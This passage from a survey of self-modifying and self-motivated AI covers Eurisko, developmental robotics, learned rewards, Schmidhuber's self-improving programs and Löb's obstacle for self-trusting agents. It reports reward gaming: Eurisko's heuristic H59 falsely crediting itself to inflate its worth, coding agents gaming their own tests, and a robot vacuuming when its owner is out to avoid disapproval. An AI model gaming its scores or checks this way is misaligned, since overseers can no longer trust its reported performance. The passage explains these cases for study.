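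The failure here is in the comparator, which ranked heuristics by a number that was supposed to reflect their usefulness but depended on a list that any heuristic could write to. The task rules still worked. The six conjectures are as good as they would have been without H59, and the tests for a legal fleet or a working circuit are unchanged. Eurisko's tricks in the war game, by contrast, exploited flaws in the task rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit made no difference. Those ships really were better under the rules, while H59 improved nothing, and its high worth could have led Eurisko to run it more often and make variants of it.

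Lenat found this kind of trick particularly difficult to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally put a small "meta-level" of code where the rest of the system could not modify it, but he does not list what it contained. Protecting only the formula for worth would not have stopped H59, which put a false entry in the list of discoverers without changing the formula. The protected code would also have had to control what could write to that list. The meta-level brought back a division between levels that Lenat had tried to do without. Coding agents have since gamed their own tests in much the same way as H59.

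Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. It was machine-made itself, and Eurisko happened to delete it among the first. If that heuristic had been last, Eurisko could have deleted every heuristic it had written.

Eurisko was less successful still when it edited the code that ran it. Lenat had stored the control procedure in the same format as everything else so that the program could improve it, but he reports that its changes always caused bugs. In the circuit work, one of these changes disabled a check on the edges of a design. Eurisko then wrongly identified a strip of tiles as a working memory cell. The strip would have worked if its ends had been joined with a half twist to form a Möbius band.

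### What Eurisko owed to its format and to Lenat

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown argue that representation, the form in which such a program stores what it knows, plays a crucial role in giving its discoveries meaning. AM stored each mathematical concept as a few lines of Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. Its test for a set of sets checked that a thing was a set and that all its elements were sets. Replacing "set" with "list" in those lines produces a working test for a list of lists. Small edits to short Lisp programs often produced real mathematical concepts, so AM could find them without knowing much about mathematics.

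With heuristics, though, almost any small edit at first made the heuristic useless or worse. Each had one slot for its conditions and one for its actions, both full of Lisp code that could run to more than a page. Over six years, Lenat and to some extent Eurisko split these slots into dozens of narrower ones, and the average entry shrank from 60 lines to 3. Edits then began to produce sensible heuristics again. For the household robot, the difference is between a page of motor code and a form with boxes for "trigger", "weight" and "amount". Replacing "frown" with "sigh" in the trigger box gives another sensible rule, whereas a random edit to the motor code will probably stop the robot working.

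This adds a condition to Sloman's case for explicit motives. Even if a system can find and read a rule, it may be unable in practice to revise it unless small changes to the rule's text make small, meaningful changes to what the rule does. Lenat's results support this, because when Eurisko worked on Lisp programs, it succeeded only with functions that were already divided into slots.

This leads to the criticism that much of the intelligence lay in the format, most of which people had designed. Eurisko did add to the format. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it found 200 interesting concepts, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot, but no powerful heuristic specific to mathematics. Lenat and Brown evidently thought it had to do more. They describe their research at the time as getting Eurisko to extend its vocabulary of slots automatically, in a 1983 passage reproduced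 in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023).

Their analysis explains the results after the fact. Lenat admits that his version is circular, because he drew his criteria for a suitable subject from the same successes and failures he used them to explain. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) judges Lenat's attempts to explain AM's problems more kindly, and notes that most AI projects of the time were not studied further after a few examples.

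For decades, no one could do a follow-up without the code, and Lenat said he had kept no copy. In November 2023, after his death, a programmer who uses the name White_Flame found files for AM, Eurisko and the war game in a public archive of Stanford's old computer system. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives* that another programmer, seveno4, then ran Eurisko with almost no changes. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 explains how to run the program on a current version of the Lisp system it was written for.

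Neither programmer set out to test Lenat's claims. The obvious experiment is to repeat the fleet design without anyone deleting or rewarding heuristics in the morning, then again with the heuristics unable to change. An exact repeat may no longer be possible, because Lenat did the tournament work on Xerox machines and the archived files are from Stanford.

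## Robots that learn which goals to pursue

Eurisko ranked its heuristics by a number that one of them could inflate. Researchers in developmental robotics, which takes ideas from how infants learn, have often ranked a robot's goals by learning progress, the rate at which its performance on each goal is changing. The robot can only find this out through practice. It sets itself a goal, attempts it and records how well it did, then prefers the goals with the fastest change.

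### How a robot chooses what to practise

Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, score each attempt to reach a goal from −1 to 0. An attempt that reaches the goal scores 0. Otherwise, the score is the negative of the remaining distance divided by the starting distance, so a robot that gets halfway scores −0.5 and one that gets no closer scores −1.

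A robot rarely attempts exactly the same goal twice, so the system groups neighbouring goals into regions. It takes the last $\zeta$ scores $\Gamma$ in a region, compares the older half with the newer half and ignores the sign of the difference:

$$\text{interest} = \frac{\left|\sum_{\text{older half}} \Gamma \;-\; \sum_{\text{newer half}} \Gamma\right|}{\zeta}$$

Suppose the household robot has three kinds of practice goal and counts the last eight attempts at each.

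| Practice goal | Older four scores | Newer four scores | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a ball to a spot on the floor | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Lift the sofa | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Put a cup on the table | −0.9, −0.8, −0.8, −0.7 | −0.5, −0.4, −0.4, −0.3 | 0.2 |

The formula gives the ball and the sofa the same interest, although the robot has mastered the ball and will never lift the sofa. In 70% of choices, Baranes and Oudeyer's system picks a region with a probability that rises with its interest, then picks a random goal inside it. In 20%, it picks a random goal from any region. In the other 10%, it picks a region by interest and sets a goal close to the one it did worst on there. If the cup, ball and sofa regions are the same size, the robot will spend about 87% of its attempts on cups and about 7% each on the ball and the sofa.

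Suppose a wheel jams and the last four scores for the ball fall to −0.4, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.8. The ball's interest value rises to 0.3, above the cup's, and the robot goes back to practising a skill it used to perform well. Baranes and Oudeyer ignore the sign of the change in scores because a robot with a broken part should at least check whether it can recover the skill.

Under this formula, luck alone can make a goal seem interesting. Suppose the robot's goal is to have the cat come to it, and the cat comes half the time whatever the robot does. Over eight attempts, chance alone gives this goal an average interest of about 0.14, not far below the cup's 0.2. Counting 80 attempts would lower that average to about 0.04, but the robot would take longer to detect real progress.

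### Goal babbling

A robot is motor babbling when it tries random motor commands to see what happens. In goal babbling, it picks an outcome and then looks for commands that produce it. Baranes and Oudeyer argue that goal babbling saves effort because many commands have the same effect. A robot exploring its commands may learn ten ways to push a ball forward when it could have learned to push the ball in ten directions.

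Researchers tested the idea on a simulated arm with 15 joints. Its goals were points on a plane, and it had to discover which ones it could reach, which were less than a ninth of the total. For a while, the arm chose almost only unreachable goals because the formula counted a falling score as interest. The early regions were large, and each had a small reachable strip along one edge, so the average score in a region started high and then fell as the arm tried the rest of it. Trying these goals helped the system divide the plane into reachable and unreachable parts, and it then chose mostly reachable goals.

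In a comparison over 15 runs per method, choosing goals by learning progress beat choosing them at random, and both beat exploring motor commands. But with a 7-joint arm and the larger plane, the arm that chose goals at random wasted so many attempts on unreachable points that for most of the experiment it did worse than one making random movements.

Baranes and Oudeyer also built a real arm with 8 joints and cheap motors, whose movements were off by 20% on average. The arm could reach less than a third of its camera's view, and from its 57th goal onwards it mainly chose goals in that part. They didn't compare the method with others in this test, but the results show that it tolerates a lot of noise. In another simulation, a four-legged robot chose positions and headings to move to. After 10,000 tries, it had moved as far as 7.5 units sideways, compared with 2.5 for the other methods.

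The goals in these experiments are the robot's own in the sense that nobody chose them one by one. A goal generator samples them, and experience changes where it samples. The formula for interest and the outer boundary of the space it samples from never change. The method still worked when the space was 100 times larger than the part the arm could reach, but in still larger spaces the arm did worse than with random movements. Baranes and Oudeyer conclude that a person has to set at least rough limits.

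### A Lego crab that could have stood still for ever

Baranes and Oudeyer's system uses learning progress only to choose what to practise. A robot can also treat its own curiosity as the reward, so that it repeats whatever it found motivating. *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning* (Merrick, 2010) compared four rewards on a crab-shaped Lego robot with one motor for its left legs and one for its right. One reward was highest for unfamiliar sensations, and another, which Merrick calls interest, was highest for moderately unfamiliar ones. The reward for competence stayed high until the robot could predict its own motivation with little error. The fourth reward was a random number. Each reward was tested in five runs of 4,000 steps, or about half an hour.

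Merrick found that all three motivated versions repeated patterns of movement significantly more than the random version, with no significant difference between the three on this measure. The novelty and interest versions returned to the same pattern up to three times, while the competence version practised a pattern for longer and then stopped repeating it. The patterns were mostly raising and lowering legs, and no version learned to walk. In an earlier experiment, a simpler robot with a single motor had learned to walk with a variant of the competence reward that also penalised keeping still.

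The interest reward worked only because Merrick had included an aversion to very familiar sensations. Without it, the crab never moved. Its interest in its starting posture fell to a tiny positive number, but every posture it had not tried had a value of zero, so standing still remained the best option. Such a robot also gets a high score for stable behaviour, because it only ever repeats one posture.

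### Goals a robot discovers

When something changes in the camera image, a robot running GRAIL stores the change as a new goal and tries to make it happen again. Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli (2016) presented the system in *GRAIL* and tested it on a simulated iCub, a child-sized humanoid, in four scenarios that involved reaching for things. The robot checks whether it has achieved a goal and generates its own learning signal when it has. According to *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019), it trains a separate skill for each goal and divides its practice so as to become reliable at all of them as fast as possible. *Intrinsic motivation and episodic memories* (Schillaci et al., 2021) describes a very simple setup, with a few round objects in front of the robot and goals stored as binary images, in which each pixel is either on or off.

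Many goals depend on others. The household robot, for example, cannot fetch a cup from a cupboard before opening the door. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning of Multiple Interrelated Tasks* (2019) describes a later version, M-GRAIL, that learns a value for each goal in each situation. That value includes 30% of the value of what the robot can do next. If fetching the cup is worth 1 and opening the door is worth nothing in itself, opening the door has a value of about 0.3, so the robot will open it.

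Most of the earlier work described above was done in simulation. *A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots* (Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2025) presents H-GRAIL, the newest system in this family, which runs on a real industrial arm. H-GRAIL starts with no goals, and a selector learns when to look for new ones and when to practise those it already has. It looks for new goals by returning to situations from which it has made discoveries before.

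The arm worked at a table with three buttons that lit up, a red cylinder and some boxes. It had six goals to find, such as pressing the green button or putting the cylinder in the square box. Halfway through each of ten runs, Romero and colleagues removed the orange button and added a round box. H-GRAIL found and learned the goals sooner than two simpler versions did, especially the goals that required picking up the cylinder first. It also adapted better to the change.

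The arm's formula for progress subtracts earlier competence from current competence and keeps the sign, so a loss of skill counts as negative progress. When the orange button is removed, competence at pressing it falls, and the arm switches to practising something else. Baranes and Oudeyer's formula, which ignores the sign, would have sent the arm back to look for the button. Their formula works better when a wheel jams and the robot can recover the lost skill. A falling score doesn't show whether a skill is recoverable, so by choosing a formula, the designers decided in advance whether the robot would err by abandoning skills it could recover or by practising ones it couldn't.

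The designers also choose what counts as an event. When the arm grasps the cylinder, it hides the cylinder from the camera, and the system stores this disappearance as a goal. If the system checked for success using only the camera image, putting the arm in front of the cylinder would count as success even without a grasp.

### Twenty-five thousand goals in words

A robot with six goals can keep a score for each, but goals in ordinary language are far too numerous for that, and most will be impossible. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *MAGELLAN*, using a small language model that acted in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. The model could pick up objects, grow plants with water, and use what it had grown to raise animals. Of the 25,000 goals it was given, four in five were impossible, usually because something necessary was missing. One in a thousand was to raise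 a carnivore, which took the longest chain of steps.

A robot that chose goals at random would make about 400,000 of its 500,000 attempts at impossible goals and only 500 at goals involving carnivores. Keeping a separate record for each goal does not help much, because each goal would get only 20 attempts on average and the results for one could not be used to predict the results for another. People can group the goals beforehand, but only if they know which ones are alike.

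MAGELLAN predicts the agent's chance of success from the wording of the goal. The language model turns the goal into a list of numbers, and a small network turns that list into a probability. Both learn from recent successes and failures. The system also keeps older copies of this predictor and measures learning progress as the absolute difference between the current prediction and an older one. When the agent gets better at raising one kind of carnivore, the predictions for similar goals change too, even if the agent has never tried them.

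Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method to reach at least 90% success on every kind of goal without using human-made groups of goals. A method that used such groups learned faster, but it had the advantage that one group contained all the impossible goals. On new goals, MAGELLAN's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the method that kept separate records and 0.09 for the one that used human-made groups. MAGELLAN's error for carnivores was 0.30.

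In the run that Gaven and colleagues plotted, the predictor grouped a few carnivore goals with the impossible ones. Such a mistake could last a long time because, late in training, a fifth of the choices are random, so a goal with no predicted progress comes up about once in 125,000 attempts. Practice on similar goals may correct the prediction sooner or reinforce it. Gaven and colleagues caution against applying their results to real settings because the model was small and the world tightly controlled.

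MAGELLAN chooses among goals but does not invent them. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023), by Cédric Colas and colleagues, uses a language model to propose goals in a text-based cooking game, describe what the agent did and judge whether it succeeded. The designer therefore doesn't have to write a list of goals. But because the same model sets and judges the goals, if it is wrong about what "a good soup" is, it will set the wrong goal and then count the result as a success.

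### Rewards that an outer loop has learned

*Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) separates goals from motivations. Greed, for example, is a motivation. It doesn't describe a state of affairs, but it can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. The paper's agents have a fixed set of motivations and take goals from a store. GRAIL can add goals to such a store, but it has the motivations its designers gave it. Changing those as well requires changing the reward.

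In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, from 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto searched for good rewards directly. They separate the reward an agent learns from and the fitness its designer cares about. For each candidate reward $r$, an agent lives a whole simulated life, learning from $r$ alone. The search then keeps the reward whose agents had the highest average fitness:

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r} \; E\,[\,F(h_r)\,]$$

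Here $h_r$ is everything that happens in the life of an agent that learns from $r$, and $F$ is the fitness of that life.

In one experiment, the agent lived on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and its fitness was the time it spent not hungry. The reward that led to the highest fitness also penalized thirst, although thirst was not part of fitness. An agent that learns slowly benefits from a signal that comes before the meal. Similarly, an owner who cares only about a tidy house might get a tidier one from a robot that is also rewarded for having a full battery.

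The agent then does pursue water. If someone changed the grid so that it could eat while thirsty, it would keep drinking when it didn't need to, and nothing that happened during its lifetime could correct the reward. Only another round of the search could do that, and the search and the measure of fitness stayed fixed throughout.

Trying candidates one by one becomes impractical for a reward with thousands of adjustable numbers. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zeyu Zheng and colleagues used a neural network as the reward. Each new agent started from scratch and learned only from the network's rewards. The outer loop calculated how a small change to each of the network's numbers would affect the designer's own reward, totaled over the agent's whole lifetime, and adjusted the network to increase that total. In small grid worlds, the learned rewards encouraged agents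 to explore and helped them cope when the value of objects changed. They also worked for agents that learned in a different way or had different actions, because the network had captured what was worth doing rather than how to do it.

This reward network takes the agent's history into account, so the same act can earn a different reward late in life than early on. The network's parameters stay fixed within a lifetime, and the outer loop changes them only between lifetimes or during training, so the agent has not revised its values, though it might appear to an observer that it has. Language models can now write a robot's reward as code, which an engineer can read, whereas a network like this one has only parameters to inspect.

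The change rule itself can also be learned. In reinforcement learning, this rule determines how an agent adjusts its policy after it sees the rewards, and researchers have written such rules by hand for decades. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a neural network as the rule instead. The network takes as input what an agent recently did, predicted and received, and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. The researchers didn't assign meanings to some of the agent's predictions in advance, so training determined what those predictions represented.

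Many agents learned in many games under a rule set by a neural network, while an outer loop adjusted the network so that the agents would collect more reward. The rule discovered on 57 Atari games outperformed the best human-designed rules on those games, and it also did well on games not used to discover it. This is strong evidence that a machine can find a better rule for changing an agent than experts have written.

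It is weaker evidence about robots that change their own rules. People chose the games, whose scores defined success, and wrote the outer procedure that improved the network. The network also stayed fixed after the search. An agent that learns under it has no more control over its change rule than the household robot with its two factory lines, although nobody wrote this rule and it is much harder to read. The outer procedure is a fixed top level, which Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried to do without.

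### Approval from people, or a purpose from the designer

All these outer loops are designed to raise a score, but a household has no such score, so somebody must decide what a robot there should come to value. Rolf and Crook, in *What if*, propose that the robot should learn this largely from how people react to it. They ask what ethics a robot that invents its own goals could have, without arguing that anyone should build one.

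Their robot has built-in motivators, such as pain and keeping itself running, and social ones, such as empathy, obedience and the need for acceptance. People's reactions shape the social ones. The robot uses both kinds to estimate how good a situation would be, even one it has never been in. It takes the best situation it can foresee as a candidate goal and checks that its value is high. For example, if it has run out of tasks and expects a cake to please its owner, it may decide to bake one. Instructions go through the same check. Obedience counts in favour of following an instruction, but the robot can still refuse if the other motivators count heavily enough against it.

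Rolf and Crook prefer this to a list of rules because a new goal puts the robot in situations its designers did not expect. Suppose a household robot's owner sends it to a cash machine. At home it is allowed to take any object its owner wants, so it may have no concept of property, and if the machine doesn't dispense the cash, the robot may not treat stealing it as wrong. A designer could add a rule for this case, but only after thinking of it. Rolf and Crook add that rules written in advance may reflect the designers' preferences more than those of the people who have to live with the robot.

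Rolf and Crook acknowledge a danger in their proposal: a robot that learns its values from people could learn to behave as badly as people do. They cite Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to, and the Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. Milgram's experiments are the better comparison, because Thibault Le Texier's archival research, published in 2019, showed that the Stanford organisers had instructed the guards in how to treat the prisoners. If a robot values obedience and acceptance, and everyone around it approves of cruelty, its estimate of the value of a cruel act will rise. Rolf and Crook think people may have to accept such failings in any robot with human-like autonomy.

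A less dramatic failure seems more likely. In another example, the robot notices that its owner dislikes the barking of the neighbours' dog and silences the dog, perhaps by killing it. The owner may be horrified, and the robot will learn from that, but too late to save the dog. The neighbours' disapproval would have counted too, but the robot never had the chance to learn from it, because it spends its days with one family and learns what that family approves of.

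Gianluca Baldassarre and colleagues, several of whom also worked on H-GRAIL, worry that a robot that follows its curiosity may become very good at things nobody needs. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024), they suggest that designers or users should give the robot a purpose, which it represents internally as "desires" that apply in any setting. These desires then direct its search for specific goals. For the household robot, the purpose might be to help keep homes tidy, the desire might be for things to be where they belong, and a goal might be to have this cup on that shelf.

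Such a robot would still discover goals for itself, but it would spend less time rolling balls down planks. It would also have a reason to leave the dog alone, since barking has nothing to do with tidiness. But much of the difficulty would move to translating the purpose into desires. Baldassarre and colleagues call this the purpose-desire alignment problem, and they list two more problems: connecting a purpose to particular goals, and deciding between desires that conflict. The neighbour's porch is an example of the alignment problem. A robot that desires things to be where they belong will find things to tidy there, even though its owner meant the purpose to apply only to the garden.

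The two proposed robots would respond differently to the neighbour's complaint. Rolf and Crook's robot would lower its estimate of how good it is to clear a porch, if it gave weight to the neighbour's opinion. A robot with a fixed purpose would treat the complaint as an obstacle or ignore it until its owner corrected the desire. But a family that thought it funny to annoy the neighbour could teach the first robot to clear the porch every day. Neither paper settles which risk is greater, because both describe designs without reporting a trial in a home. H-GRAIL's design does not include a purpose, and its arm learned to press buttons because they lit up.

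## Learning programs that revise how they learn

The learning rule that Oh and colleagues discovered stayed fixed once an agent began to use it. Since the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on programs whose change rule can change while they run. Such a program needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones, and he has proposed two. In one, the program keeps a change only while its record of rewards supports it. In the other, it makes a change only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

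### Judging a change by what followed it

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe the method that uses the record. Before the program changes any part of itself, it saves the old version on a stack, a store in which the last item added is the first to come out. It also notes the time and its total reward so far. At occasional checkpoints, the success-story algorithm works out the average reward per unit of time since each change that still stands. If $R(t)$ is the total reward at time $t$, and the surviving changes date from $t_1$, $t_2$ and so on up to $t_n$, the rates must rise from each change to the next:

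$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_n)}{t-t_n}$$

If the latest change breaks this pattern, the algorithm restores the old version and tests the change before it.

Suppose the household robot earns a reward of 1 for every room it tidies and has earned 30 by hour 100, a rate of 0.30 an hour. It made change A at hour 40, when its total was 6, and has since earned 24 in 60 hours, a rate of 0.40. It made change B at hour 80, when its total was 24, and has since earned 6 in 20 hours, a rate of 0.30. The algorithm undoes B because B's rate does not exceed A's, and keeps A because A's rate exceeds the lifetime rate. B fails even though its rate equals the lifetime rate, because the robot was earning 0.45 an hour between the two changes and slowed down after B.

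B might have passed at a later checkpoint. Suppose B made the robot practise a new grip, and this raised its reward to 0.8 an hour from hour 100 onwards. By hour 120 its total would have been 46, with a rate of 0.50 since A and 0.55 since B, and both changes would have passed. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can choose the best checkpoint times in advance without knowing how long a reward will take to arrive. They let the program influence the timing, so it can delay its evaluation, but it cannot alter the comparison.

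The algorithm is designed to credit each change with everything that happened afterwards, because a better way of learning may help only through later changes. But a useless change can also survive if a useful one soon follows it, or if the robot is lucky. If the family keeps buying things and every room takes longer to tidy each week, the robot's rate will fall whatever it does, and the algorithm will undo good changes along with bad ones. Undoing a change restores only the program, so if B led the robot to break a vase, undoing B will not repair it.

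The self-applying frown rule deleted two of its own lines and was left with a bad rule it could not correct. Under the success-story algorithm, the deleted lines would be saved on the stack, and a checkpoint could restore them if frowns lowered the reward and became more frequent. The algorithm would not help if the robot learned to vacuum while its owner was out, because there would be fewer frowns and the change would look like a success.

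### Half a million changes, of which 200 survived

In one of the 1997 experiments, a program could change how often it changed itself. It had 50 cells, each with a set of probabilities for seven instructions, and it ran by drawing instructions from these probabilities. Five of the instructions did arithmetic, copied numbers or jumped back to the start. The sixth raised a chosen probability by 15% and was the only way to alter the probabilities. The seventh ended a series of such changes. The program drew the sixth instruction in the same way as the others, so it could make that instruction more or less likely. No probability could fall below 0.001, so the program could never completely lose the ability to change itself.

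The program had to compute functions of the numbers it received, starting with $x + y$ and ending with $(x + y - z)^8$. Its reward was 1 for an answer within 0.0001 of the correct value and 0 otherwise, and the functions gradually got harder as it improved. After about 100 million trials, it could compute the hardest function almost perfectly. It had found a short routine that computes $x + y - z$ with two subtractions, then squares the result three times.

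Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about $10^{17}$ trials for the hardest function, a billion times as many as the program used. The comparison is weak because the program had first worked through four easier functions, an advantage random search would not have had.

The program made about 500,000 changes to its own probabilities, and only about 200 remained at the end. It soon made the self-change instruction much more frequent, then made it rarer when there was little left to learn. It is unclear whether this helped, because the program was not compared with one whose rate of self-change stayed fixed.

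Another experiment in the same paper tested the value of undoing changes. A simulated agent searched for short programs that would lead it to goals in a maze, and after each success it made the instructions in the successful program more likely. It went through four sets of goals, each containing one more difficult goal than the last. With the best learning rate for each version, the whole series took 1.82 million steps without the success-story algorithm and 873,000 with it. The agent ended with 996 changes in force without the algorithm and 63 with it. Much of the benefit came after the fifth goal, when the agent favored the shortest solution for that goal too strongly. Undoing some changes made the sixth goal easier to find. But the agent's learning rule was fixed, so the result supports undoing bad changes but does not show that recursion helps.

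### Weights that rewrite themselves

The success-story algorithm is separate from the rules it evaluates. Schmidhuber also designed neural networks that change their own learning rules with no check on the changes while they run. A network's weights form a table of numbers called the weight matrix. His 1993 thought experiment, *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, gives every connection in a network an address. Some of the network's outputs select a connection to read, and the network receives that connection's weight through a special input. Other outputs select a connection to change and set the size of the change. The weights that produce these outputs also have addresses, so the network can change the weights that control how it modifies itself.

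Schmidhuber reported no tests of this design. Training it requires storage that grows with the square of the number of connections, so 1,000 connections need about a million stored numbers. He also warned that training could easily get stuck at poor solutions.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, made the idea practical by letting the matrix change many weights at once. For each input $x_t$, the matrix produces an output, a key $k_t$, a query $q_t$ and a strength $\beta_t$. The key selects a response to change, and the query fetches a response to move it towards:

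$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar{v}_t) \otimes \phi(k_t)$$

Here $\bar{v}_t$ is the matrix's current response to the key and $v_t$ is its response to the query. $\sigma$ turns the strength $\beta_t$ into a number between 0 and 1, $\phi$ rescales the key, and $\otimes$ spreads the change over the matrix. If the key selects a single column, the response to the key is 2, the response to the query is 6 and $\sigma(\beta_t)$ is 0.5, then the new response to the key is 4. The same matrix produced the key, the query and the strength, so each update can affect how the matrix makes the next one.

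Irie and colleagues tested whether this helps by comparing the self-referential network with DeltaNet, in which one set of weights stays fixed after training and rewrites a second set. On a standard test of learning new image classes from five examples each, DeltaNet did slightly better, with 62.7% correct against 61.4%. When the images switched to a different collection partway through, the self-referential network scored 53.3% on the new collection and DeltaNet 50.4%. On unfamiliar levels of six video games, the self-referential network scored 20.0, DeltaNet 18.6 and a version with no self-modification 15.3. The scores varied by nearly 2 points between runs and sets of levels. Changing weights during play clearly helped in the games, but the extra benefit of also changing the weights that direct those changes is too small to be sure of.

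An outer training procedure chose the network's starting weights, and the update formula never changes. Within those limits, the network can drift, because nothing undoes a bad update until the weights are reset. Irie and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees the network's changes to itself will preserve its training objective in the long run. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) uses the same kind of matrix in a program that learns a series of tasks, and training again sets only the starting weights.

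### Judging a change by proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is based on the idea that a proof could rule out a harmful change before the program makes it, whereas a reward record can show only what happened afterward. One part of its software acts in the world and can start out as any ordinary learning program. The other part searches for proofs that a rewrite of the software would be useful.

The proofs start from axioms, which are statements the machine accepts without proof. These describe its hardware, its initial software, the rewards and penalties attached to events, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and its designers' assumptions about the environment. Another axiom defines the utility function. For the household robot, the axioms might include the battery power needed to lift a cup and the probability that someone has moved the rug. The axioms can describe the machine's own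 software without circularity because a program can contain instructions for printing its own code.

The searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and divides its time among them in proportion to their initial probabilities. In phase $i$, a program with probability $P$ gets up to $2^i P$ steps. One with a probability of 1/8 gets 2 steps in phase 4 and 128 in phase 10, so a slow program eventually gets enough steps to finish. This can take a very long time for improbable programs. If each instruction has ten equally likely options, a program of 20 instructions has a probability of $10^{-20}$. Even if it needed only 20 steps to write its proof, the search could take more than 60,000 years at a billion steps per second.

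A rewrite goes ahead only if the machine proves that its expected utility $u$ satisfies

$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

The right-hand side includes the value of any rewrite that the present searcher might find later. Suppose a rewrite would give the robot an expected utility of 500, and keeping its present software without any further rewrites would give 480. If the searcher could be expected to find a better rewrite by tomorrow, and this raised the value of waiting to 520, the condition would fail and the robot would keep searching. The proof does not have to calculate these values, only show which is higher.

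The rewrite can replace the proof searcher, the axioms and even the utility function, but the machine must judge the new utility function by the old one. It could switch to a formula that ranks outcomes the same way and is quicker to compute, but not to one that gives huge rewards for nothing, unless the old function also favoured the switch. Schmidhuber notes that a machine may delete its proof searcher if its best option is to repeat one simple action as fast as possible. It would then have a fixed rule, like the household robot after its second frown, but it would have proved beforehand that this was best.

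### What the optimality theorem leaves open

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that any rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", which here means that switching has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find something else. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, because some useful rewrites have no proof and others have proofs too long to find in the time available. If it finds none, the machine keeps its original software.

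The theorem also relies on the axioms being true of the machine and its surroundings. If they are not, a rewrite that the machine has proved useful may not be useful. For example, if the axioms state that the rug never moves, the robot may prove that it should always cross the hall at full speed, then trip when someone has moved the rug. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. Strictly, this is not enough, because consistent axioms can still have false consequences.

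A more basic difficulty arises when the machine itself must judge a new proof searcher. A better searcher is valuable mainly for the later rewrites it will find, which the machine does not yet know. The machine must therefore rely on the general principle that a rewrite is useful if the searcher proves it useful. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that limits when a proof system can prove such a principle about itself.

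### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A tiling agent approves of successors that decide in the same way it does, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. This involves reasoning about a successor too clever to predict in detail, which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call "Vingean reflection" in a 2015 paper of that name, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The old robot can't predict everything a cleverer one would do, because then it could do those things itself.

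Suppose the household robot acts only when its proof system, T, proves an action safe. It is considering whether to hand over to a faster robot that follows the same rule and also uses T. Since it cannot list the new robot's future actions, it reasons in general terms:

1. The new robot performs an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
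3. So every action the new robot performs is safe.

The old robot can confirm step 1 by reading the new robot's code. Step 2 is the problem, because the old robot also reasons in T, and T would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable. According to Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves X, then X" for some statement X, then T also proves X. So T can prove step 2 for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. The old robot would have to prove each action safe separately, which reasoning in general terms was meant to avoid.

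The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X". Add the assumption that X is false, and call the larger system T*. Because X is false in T*, T* proves that T does not prove X. T* also proves that if T does not prove X, then adding "X is false" to T cannot cause a contradiction. T* therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "X is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves X.

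If T could prove step 2 for every statement, it could prove step 2 for "0 = 1" and would then prove that 0 = 1. The old robot faces the same difficulty even if there is no new robot. It cannot prove in this general way that its actions tomorrow will be safe when those actions will depend on proofs it finds overnight.

This problem affects even simple changes to a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine might easily prove the value of doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and the machine may be unable to prove that in general. The lack of a proof does not make the new robot unsafe. If everything T proves is true, all three steps are correct, but the old robot cannot establish the second one. A robot that required a proof would therefore reject good successors.

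### Partial ways round it

One solution is to let each robot use a stronger proof system than its successor. A system can prove that a suitable weaker system is reliable, so a robot with 100 extra layers of axioms could approve a successor with 99, which could approve one with 98. After 100 handovers, no layers would be left. Each robot could also prove less than the one before, even though each is supposed to be an improvement.

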